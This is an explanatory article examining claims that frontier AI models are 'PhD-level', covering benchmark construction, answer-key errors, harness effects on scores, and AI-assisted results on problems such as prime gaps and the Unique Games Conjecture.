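# Are frontier AI models really "PhD-level" experts?

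## What have AI leaders claimed, and what would make it true?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models are built around large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI all make them. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare models with each other or with people. Some benchmarks consist of questions that specialists wrote to test other specialists.

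Since 2024, the heads of AI companies have described their models, or the ones they expected to build next, as "PhD-level". Rivals and outside researchers have disputed the phrase. The dispute is partly about what the models can do and partly about what the phrase means, since some people who use it claim much more than others.

### The claims, 2024 to 2026

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made a modest version of the claim in a talk at Dartmouth's engineering school on 8 June 2024. She predicted that in the coming years computers may show PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks", as Golec (2024) reported in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*.

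Musk dropped both limits in July 2025. When he launched Grok 4, xAI's new model, he called it "better than PhD level in everything", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. He was a little more careful on the launch livestream, where he limited the comparison to academic questions and granted that Grok 4 might at times lack common sense and had not yet discovered any new physics. Other people mostly left out these important qualifications when they repeated the line.

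A month later, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the launch audience that using it was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand" (Associated Press, *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update*, 2025). Musk had compared his model with people who hold doctorates, while Altman presented GPT-5 as an expert the public could consult.

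Altman also told reporters that GPT-3 had felt to him like a high school student and GPT-4 like a college student, and that GPT-5 was the first to feel like an expert, the BBC reported. In her Dartmouth talk fourteen months earlier, Murati had compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a high school student. Both were senior people at OpenAI, yet they placed GPT-4 at different levels, and neither based the comparison on a test. Altman said only how the models "felt", so his comparison is evidence of little more than his impression.

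OpenAI's written announcement made a narrower claim than its chief executive did. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) used the words "PhD-level intelligence" in a passage about tone, which said the new model should flatter less and feel more like "a helpful friend" who is very clever. Another result in the announcement bears more directly on expertise. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on an internal benchmark of knowledge work from more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics and engineering, and found it "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases", which means the experts did better in the rest. The announcement also told users that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional. These results are respectable for a product, but they do not describe an expert in any field.

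By September 2026 OpenAI had moved on to a bigger term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI as intelligent as a human being in all areas. At a press briefing on 3 September for the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was asked whether Astra might mark the arrival of AGI. "I think it might be about this model," he said, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide. His fuller wording, in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), was more hedged. He said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the era had begun, and that people looking back in a couple of years might date it to about this time.

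Brockman's claim is broader than Altman's, but it doesn't imply doctoral-level ability. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Franzen (2026) presents this definition alongside Brockman's remark in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Meeting it would require a system to finish work with little supervision, which is far more than giving good answers to hard questions. But most economically valuable work doesn't require a doctorate, so a system could in principle meet the charter's definition and still be unable to write an acceptable thesis.

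It is hard to hold OpenAI to the term "AGI" when its chief executive, Sam Altman, uses it so loosely. Information Age noted that he had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that his position in January was that AI was already starting to slip past AGI towards something smarter than all humans combined.

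### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

People often quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, alongside these claims, but his best-known phrase is a prediction about future AI. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. He thought this could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

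So the bar is well above a doctorate, and the claim is a forecast. It will be true if models meet that bar by the predicted date. Neither the errors nor the exam scores of models from 2024 or 2025 settle whether it is true.

Amodei's timeline has stayed roughly the same since. At Davos in January 2025, he said AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two or three years (recalled in Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). At Davos in January 2026, Kahn reported, he said models would replace the work of all software developers within a year (by January 2027) and reach "Nobel-level" scientific research in several fields within two (by January 2028). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the same month, he still described the country of geniuses as a future development, perhaps only a year or two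 away.

### The objections

Demis Hassabis, then head of the competing lab Google DeepMind, told the All-In Summit in September 2025 that talk of "PhD intelligences" was "nonsense" (Windows Central, *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"*). He said chatbots still got simple things wrong when someone phrased the question a certain way, and that they lacked continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skill after training ends. Unlike a doctoral student, who spends years getting better at one problem, a model finishes training before the user's first question. Whatever it appears to remember afterwards comes from notes that other software feeds back to it.

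Hassabis went on to say, in remarks that get less attention, that the models "have some capabilities that are PhD-level" but are "not generally capable". He was conceding Murati's forecast almost word for word, fifteen months after she made it. He objected to the claim that the models are PhD-level at "anything" or "everything".

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had already named the pattern he was describing. In 2024 Karpathy coined "jagged intelligence" for ability that is very high on some tasks and poor on others that people find no harder. A model might solve a difficult mathematics problem and then misjudge whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. In a June 2025 podcast interview, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the current stage of AI "artificial jagged intelligence" and tentatively credited the term to Karpathy.

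Jaggedness weakens the common inference that someone who can do hard things can also do easy ones. Karpathy pointed out that in humans most kinds of knowledge and problem-solving improve together from childhood on. Someone who can pass a graduate physics exam can almost certainly also count, follow instructions and notice that a question makes no sense. An employer therefore does not test a person for those basic skills, but would have to test a model for them.

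Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, published *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* within days of the GPT-5 launch. The essay collected errors that users had found, including a faulty physics explanation in OpenAI's own launch demonstration and a failure to follow the rules of chess. A few counterexamples are enough to refute a universal claim like "an expert in anything", but the list doesn't show how often such errors occur. Such lists also go out of date quickly, and someone would have to test GPT-6 Astra on the same problems before citing them against it.

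Hassabis has repeated his objection through 2026, while his forecast has moved. At Davos in January, he said current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, which he put five to ten years away, Kahn reported. In New Delhi in February, according to NewKerala (2026), he said models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could still make mistakes in elementary maths, and were poor at some things, "including sometimes the same things" they were good at. Continual learning was the first of three gaps he listed there, NDTV reported in *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*. In April, he included it among the problems he called "still unsolved" in Y Combinator's interview *Demis Hassabis*.

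By then he expected AGI around 2030, and he gave a similar date in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June. In October, according to Kanchwala's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* profile, he expected it within two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. His standard for AGI stayed high throughout. One test he proposes is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

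Brockman's announcement also drew objections. Four days after the release, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, confidently predicted to Information Age that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which Astra fails. He gave no example. Brockman had pointed to Astra's very high score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the model and acknowledged meaningful progress, but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

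OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked "Which humans? Smarter at what?", and under what conditions and with what tools. She argued that without settled answers, nobody can say whether Astra qualifies. The same questions apply to the term "PhD-level".

### Who gains from the phrase

Nearly everyone in this argument has a commercial interest in it. The Associated Press noted that when Altman called GPT-5 an expert in anything, OpenAI's valuation had reached $300 billion and the company was trying to raise huge sums for chips and data centres. Carissa Véliz of the Institute for Ethics in AI told the BBC that the launch talk could be "mostly marketing", because companies might need to keep up the hype for fear that a bubble would burst. Jensen Huang, who announced that "AGI has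 arrived" when Astra came out, runs Nvidia, the chipmaker that is one of OpenAI's major partners. In Dartmouth's campus newspaper, the student Will Elliott responded to Murati's talk by advising readers to remember that AI leaders speak "in both an educational and a sales capacity".

The doubters have interests too. Hassabis was talking about "our competitors" when he said "nonsense". At Stanford he suggested that the public senses ulterior motives behind some of the industry's messaging, including "raising money", but he heads a competing lab himself. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said at Davos that language models will never reach humanlike intelligence. He had just left Meta, as Kahn explained, to found a company based on a different approach. Marcus writes books and a newsletter that draw on the industry's failures.

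This suggests giving extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's own interests, though it doesn't settle who is right. Hassabis's "nowhere near" applied to Google's own Gemini models as well as everyone else's, and OpenAI itself published the result in which experts still beat GPT-5 in about half the cases.

### What a doctorate certifies

A doctorate is a research degree. The candidate spends several years on one narrow problem and writes a thesis, and examiners award the degree if they judge that the thesis makes an original contribution to knowledge. Many programmes, especially in the United States, also set qualifying examinations early on. Passing them allows a student to proceed with the research, but no university awards the degree for the examinations alone.

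A doctorate also covers a single field. A chemistry doctorate doesn't show expertise in contract law, so an expert "in anything" has no human counterpart. Nobody with a doctorate would meet the bar that Hassabis set either, "performing across the board at the PhD level". Both men took a deliberately narrow credential and applied it to every field, one to praise the models and the other to fault them.

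A PhD is also not a licence to practise a profession. Doctors, lawyers and engineers qualify by other routes, usually with a period of supervised work. Still, people who hire someone with a doctorate expect that person to have the knowledge and also to check their own results, see a long project through, and say when a question lies outside their field.

"PhD-level" can therefore mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence. One is that a model passes examinations written for people with doctorates. Elliott suspected that Murati meant little more than a higher score on one set of 448 multiple-choice questions, and Musk's remark about academic questions also fits this reading. This claim is supported only if a model matches the score of human specialists under fair conditions, on questions whose answers were not in its training data.

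"PhD-level" can also mean that a model does original research, which is what the degree certifies. Amodei's "Nobel-level" forecast is a stronger claim of this kind. The evidence for such claims must be new results that specialists accept as correct and valuable, with an honest account of how much of the work humans did, including who chose the problem.

It can also mean that someone can rely on a model to do an expert's work, day after day, without a second expert checking every line. Altman promised this to the public when he said "on demand", and OpenAI's charter sets this standard for most of the economy. Besides the model's average score, a client needs to know how often it is wrong, how bad its errors are, and whether it gives any warning when a task is beyond its ability.

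## What do scores on expert-level exams show?

The 448 multiple-choice questions that Elliott suspected Murati had in mind make up GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", which covers biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein and seven colleagues released it in late 2023. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company wrote that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA.

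### How Rein's team built GPQA

The team paid specialists who had or were pursuing doctorates to write multiple-choice questions in their own fields, each with four options. A second specialist in the same field tried each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a third specialist tried the new version. Three skilled people from other fields also tried it, with unrestricted use of the web. These outsiders spent more than half an hour per question on average but got only 34% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. This is why the questions are called "Google-proof".

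The specialists got only 65% of GPQA's questions right. Some questions were flawed, and some specialists made mistakes. *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, a New York University blog post by one of GPQA's authors, tries to estimate how much each contributed. In a quarter of the cases where a specialist disagreed with the question's writer, the specialist later described a clear mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the 65% to about 74%, so up to 26% of the questions may be flawed. More thorough checking would have been expensive. The project had already cost about $120,000, with experts paid almost $100 an hour.

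Companies usually quote scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. For a question to qualify, both specialists who checked it had to answer correctly, or just one if the other had made a demonstrable mistake. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* adds that no more than one of the three non-specialists could have answered correctly.

This rule makes it hard to set an expert baseline for Diamond, the score that human specialists got under stated conditions. The original checkers scored 81.3% on Diamond, according to LabIndex, but the team had picked the questions partly because those same people got them right, so a fair comparison needs experts who had not checked the questions. For the o1 launch, OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer them, and they scored "just under 70%", according to press coverage quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

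That exercise is the origin of the often-quoted 69.7%. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page wrongly credits the figure to the original paper, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 65% as the Diamond baseline, although the specialists got that score on the full pool of questions. OpenAI's announcement didn't explain how many experts took part, how long they had, or whether each answered only questions in their own field. So 69.7% is a rough baseline, and it came from a company whose own model then scored higher.

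### From 39% to 96%

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. In OpenAI's September 2024 tests, GPT-4o scored 50.6% and o1 scored 77.3%, higher than the recruited experts. o1's lead came mostly from physics, where it scored 92.8%, compared with 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI added that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD "in all respects". Altman left out that qualification when he launched GPT-5 eleven months later.

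GPT-5 scored 85.6% in Vals AI's tests. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement listed 96.0% for Astra, and Artificial Analysis got 96.3% and 96.1% in its own runs at two settings. The best models therefore beat the only fresh panel of PhDs on this exam by about 26 points, a gap too large for any plausible error in the baseline to close.

Small gaps between the models' scores could be due to chance. Astra answered 190 of the 198 questions correctly, or 96.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced, scored 94.6%. That is a lead of 1.4 percentage points, or about three questions. The standard error of a single run, which measures how much luck in the choice of questions could move the score, is the square root of 0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 198, also about 1.4 points. OpenAI also reported the best result at any reasoning setting, which slightly raises such scores.

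Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on GPQA for this reason. In May, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, called GPQA "clearly saturated" in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026).

Flawed questions also make the last few percentage points harder to interpret. LabIndex reports an Epoch estimate that about 8% of Diamond's questions, or some 16, may be invalid. Astra missed only eight questions, so if the estimate is right, it gave the official answer to at least eight flawed ones. It could have done so without cheating. The NYU post describes a quantum physics question with a wrong coefficient, where a physicist could still work out the intended answer by elimination. But the post also points out that past a certain score,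 models improve largely by getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, can also inflate scores. GPQA has been public since 2023. Epoch AI compared companies' own GPQA scores for eight models with its independent runs and found that they matched closely, so the companies were not overstating their results. That check can't detect contamination, because a model that had memorised an answer would also get the question right in Epoch's runs.

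A cybersecurity test in the Astra announcement gives a better idea of the possible effect. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen those flaws, so it built a new version of the test from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra's score fell to 39.0%. The perfect score was a poor guide to Astra's performance on newer flaws, though some of the drop may have other causes, since the new flaws may be harder and OpenAI warned that some might be impossible to exploit under the test's rules.

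Test conditions can change a score more than any of this. GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% on Diamond when the UK AI Security Institute tested it and 86.6% when Vals AI did. The most likely reason is that the model spent less time thinking in the institute's run, which finished the whole exam in about two minutes. In Vals AI's tests, it took an average of 86 seconds per question. Scoring rules also affect results. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, refuses many biology and chemistry questions for safety reasons, and Vals AI passed those questions to an older Claude model. Together the two models scored 93.2%. If the refusals count as failures, the score falls to about 56%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

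### What a multiple-choice exam leaves out

GPQA doesn't test whether a model can choose a good research question. Each item states a problem in a paragraph and gives four options, one of which is correct. Scientists have to find a question worth asking, often without knowing whether it has an answer, and a doctoral student who chooses badly can lose a year.

The exam also gives no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses whenever it is stuck can expect to get a quarter of those questions right, but a doctor or engineer who guessed like that would be dangerous. Artificial Analysis runs a separate test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, which records how often a model attempts an answer on questions it fails to get right. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate was 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the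 model* reports a rate of 51% for Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. Fable 5.1 and Astra both score above 93% on GPQA, but on the AA-Omniscience questions they fail to get right, they give a wrong answer more often than they admit ignorance.

Exam questions also take much less time than PhD research. GPQA allowed roughly 15 minutes for an expert to check a question, while a thesis takes years. Tests with longer tasks can reveal differences between models that score almost the same on GPQA. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 research tasks that models carry out on a computer, Astra scored 64.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4%, though they were three questions apart on GPQA.

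### Humanity's Last Exam

After models mastered the older exams, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) compiled a harder one, *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), for the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It has 2,500 questions at the frontier of many subjects in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. About a quarter are multiple choice, and 14% require reading a diagram or figure. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed. Scale AI describes a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

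Contributors had to show that current models got their question wrong. This kept out easy questions, but it also let in questions whose official answer was wrong, because a model that answered them correctly would be marked wrong. Reviewers could have caught these errors, but the rules did not require them to fully verify an explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

Specialists at FutureHouse, a San Francisco non-profit that builds AI tools for scientists, found that published research directly contradicted the official answers to 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, 2025). One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of terrestrial matter, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms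 of oganesson have ever been made, that it is probably a solid, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases don't count it as terrestrial matter. It also called the question trivia.

HLE's organisers responded with their own review, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of answers in biology, chemistry and health. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, which is close to FutureHouse's method. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions and found wrong or unphysical answers to 16. *HLE-Verified* (2026) sorts the exam's faults into types, including questions with too little information to solve them and answers that contradict their own worked solutions.

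In September 2026, Astra scored 57.2% on HLE with tools and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. HLE has 2,500 questions, so the standard error is about one point and the gap is too large to be chance, unlike the gap on GPQA, where Astra was ahead. The two models may not have had the same tools, though. Neither score is easy to translate into "PhD-level", because the launch table gives no human result and a specialist in one of HLE's subjects would struggle with most of the others. Errors in the answer key would also keep even a perfect expert below 100%, so the models are closer to the highest achievable score than their results suggest.

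### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a more demanding exam that covers only mathematics. Mathematicians wrote original problems that typically take a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and sometimes days. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate level to problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch keeps nearly all of the problems private so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. A model can reason at length and run its own programs. It submits an answer that a computer can check, often a whole number, but doesn't have to prove that the answer is right, as a mathematician would.

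Some of the best problem-setters in mathematics wrote these problems, but they also contained errors, far more than Epoch AI had believed. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch said it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42%, and Epoch removed 12 problems altogether.

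Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. This matters when interpreting Astra's Tier 4 score of 97.6%. The tier has 43 problems, two of them public, so the score means Astra solved 40 of the 41 private ones.

Access alone is unlikely to explain Astra's result, because OpenAI's table gave Claude Fable 5.1, whose maker has no such access, a score of 87.8%, or 36 of 41 problems. TNW, citing an investigation by *Fortune*, reported that OpenAI changed that score after publication, first to 78% (four fewer problems) and then to 83% (two more). OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few points with the version of the model and the test set-up. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called the practice "benchmaxxing", meaning re-running tests under different conditions until the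 number improves. Astra's result is extraordinary by the standard of any mathematics exam, but the exact size of its lead is uncertain.

### Chollet's objection, and the test he built on it

François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, has argued since 2019 that exams of this kind measure the wrong thing. He argued that, with enough practice material, engineers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a task nobody had prepared it for. He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills from limited experience. The foundation accordingly defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

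Hassabis's complaint about continual learning is similar. A GPQA score measures only the knowledge and reasoning a model has when the exam starts.

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use abstract puzzles that need no specialist knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. People find this fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version, and that every task in the second was solved by at least two members of the public. Astra scores 98.5% on the first version and 95.0% on the second.

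ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. About 500 members of the public played the games first. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. Scores depend on how few actions a model needs, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the model finished 60% of the games.

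ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on these games with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with a second one, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that sets a model's tools, memory and prompts during a test. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

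OpenAI had argued for these features two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again using only a record of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

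Memory mattered more than thinking time for Astra. It scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Which score to use depends on what the reader wants to know. The higher score is closer to what OpenAI's customers will see, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool include the memory features. A person playing the games also remembers what they were thinking a move ago. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to cope with it. It is a mistake to compare scores across the two setups, as OpenAI's launch table did when it put Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW pointed out in a correction to its own coverage that the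 like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump in one generation.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to remain less efficient than people, needing many more attempts even when they eventually succeeded. In its post, which Chollet reviewed before publication, the foundation acknowledges Astra's result as a "material milestone".

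But the foundation had warned at the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games are small, with fixed rules and preset goals. Mike Knoop, Chollet's co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation is now working out how to test open-ended innovation, where the player has no hidden goal to find.

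## Can the models do original research?

In March 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Big Technology* podcast that a language model good enough to feel like a person with a PhD beside you would still be only a huge memory with good retrieval. He said it could not invent solutions to new problems, which is what people with PhDs do.

Other critics made narrower claims. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that a right answer doesn't show that a model has grasped the concept behind it. Her group had found that some models scored lower when the surface details of an analogy puzzle were changed. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued that language models can't plan or check their own work unaided. He thought they were useful for guessing solutions if a separate, reliable program tested each guess.

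In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, the best-known evidence for this side. They tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles and beat ordinary language models on medium ones, but past a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that size they also wrote less working, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

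Alex Lawsen, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replied within days. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767, and a model that has to list them all runs out of space. When he asked for a short program to print the moves instead, models handled 15 discs. He also noticed that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people if the boat holds three, yet Apple had marked models as failing those cases. Lawsen later said that his paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but both points are sound.

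They explain only part of the collapse. A ten-disc tower takes 1,023 moves, which fit comfortably within the output limit, and the models also failed at solvable river crossings of about a dozen moves. The puzzles are weak evidence about research anyway, because a mathematician would also write a program rather than list 32,767 moves by hand.

### The Erdős announcement

An episode in October 2025 fitted LeCun's description almost exactly. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists which are still open. Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He listed a problem as open if he knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found published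 papers that he had missed. Weil and a colleague, Sébastien Bubeck, took their posts down.

Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it isn't original research. Seven months later, GPT-5.5 Pro solved an Erdős problem that was still open, the unit distance problem. The problem, from 1946, is to determine how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it one of the central open problems of discrete geometry in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*.

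### Prime gaps, from 246 to 186

A result from September 2026 shows in more detail what a model can add. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, as 11 and 13 do. Nobody has proved it, so mathematicians try to prove that infinitely many pairs differ by at most some larger number. Yitang Zhang gave the first proof for any fixed number in 2013, with a bound of 70 million. James Maynard reduced the bound to 600. Polymath, an online collaboration that Terence Tao proposed, lowered it to 246 in 2014, and it stayed there for twelve years.

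The method starts with a pattern of k whole numbers, h₁ to hₖ, that could in principle all become prime when the same number n is added to each. (The pattern 0, 2, 4 doesn't qualify, because 3 always divides one of n, n + 2 and n + 4.) Mathematicians give each n between x and 2x a weight of zero or more. For each n, they count the primes among n + h₁, …, n + hₖ, subtract one, and multiply the result by the weight. If these products add up to a positive total, at least one n must give two primes, and those primes are at most hₖ − h₁ apart. If this works for every large x, there are infinitely many such pairs.

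A pattern with fewer numbers gives a better bound but makes a positive total harder to achieve. The shortest usable pattern of 50 numbers has length 246, and the shortest of 49 has length 240.

To estimate the total, mathematicians need to know how evenly primes are spread among the possible remainders on division by q. An older theorem covers every q up to a certain size. Newer estimates, of the type Zhang introduced, cover larger q, but only those without large prime factors. Polymath used only the older theorem to get its bound of 246, because the restriction on prime factors would have worsened the bound more than the larger range improved it. Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, combined the older theorem with the newer estimates. She had to prove new versions of the estimates with looser conditions and find a way to integrate polynomials in 49 variables, a calculation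 that standard software could never have finished. This lowered the bound to 240, the smallest improvement possible. She presented the result as a proof of concept and expected the method to lower the bound further with more time and computing power.

According to *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子* (梦晨, 2026), Julia Stadlmann had worked on the problem for two years without AI. She posted her paper on 31 August after hearing that OpenAI was about to announce a result on the same problem. A few days later, OpenAI announced a bound of 186, which it said Astra had "helped establish".

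Weijie Su, an OpenAI researcher and professor of statistics, told 韩 (2026) in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* that he had tried the problem on an internal version of Astra on 15 August, mainly to test the model. He and the model reached 240, then moved fairly quickly to 188. Most of the effort went into the last step to 186, which meant reducing the pattern from 41 numbers to 40. Su said the proof was finished and checked before Stadlmann's paper appeared. Two other companies announced bounds of 212 and 188 on 3 September. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematics forum Mathstodon, wrote that the 212 bound built on Stadlmann's work and agreed with Tao that the race was an "unedifying spectacle".

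Su did not consider 186 a major breakthrough. The proof uses more of the ways to factor q, which lets the weights cover a wider range, but it stays within the framework Maynard and Tao developed. Even with a strong unproved assumption, that framework has lowered the bound only to 6. Still, a new theorem that uses a new technique on a problem where specialists had been stuck for twelve years is the kind of contribution examiners look for in a thesis. A person chose the problem, though, and Su, who is not a number theorist, said specialists should make the final judgment on the details.

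### New ideas

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation method is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast way to do it. The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

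Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written by her husband, includes the messages she sent him that night. Proofs in this area usually depend on a code, a redundant way of writing down a proposed solution so that a checker can catch errors by reading only a few symbols. Moshkovitz wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". This code differed from the long code and the short code, which researchers already knew. She also suspected that a more natural proof might exist. This was her first impression, but few people were better placed to recognise a borrowed idea.

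Other results did borrow existing ideas, and used them well. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in two of the solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions "deeply creative". He added that human mathematicians are also said to rely on a few tricks.

Some of the models' answers contradicted what specialists believed. Aaronson wrote that most specialists had expected the opposite answer to a problem about quantum computers that he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that in late October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain problems take to solve. A system that only repeated what the field already believed would have got both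 wrong. In November, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of primes open since 1859, in 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The October release was uneven, however. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, complained that OpenAI had failed to credit other people's ideas, spread 372 results over 719 documents and published errors serious enough to require retraction. Lean certificates have been a good guide to which results to trust. Aaronson wrote that, by 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a certificate, while several without one had been withdrawn.

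### Proofs that few people can follow

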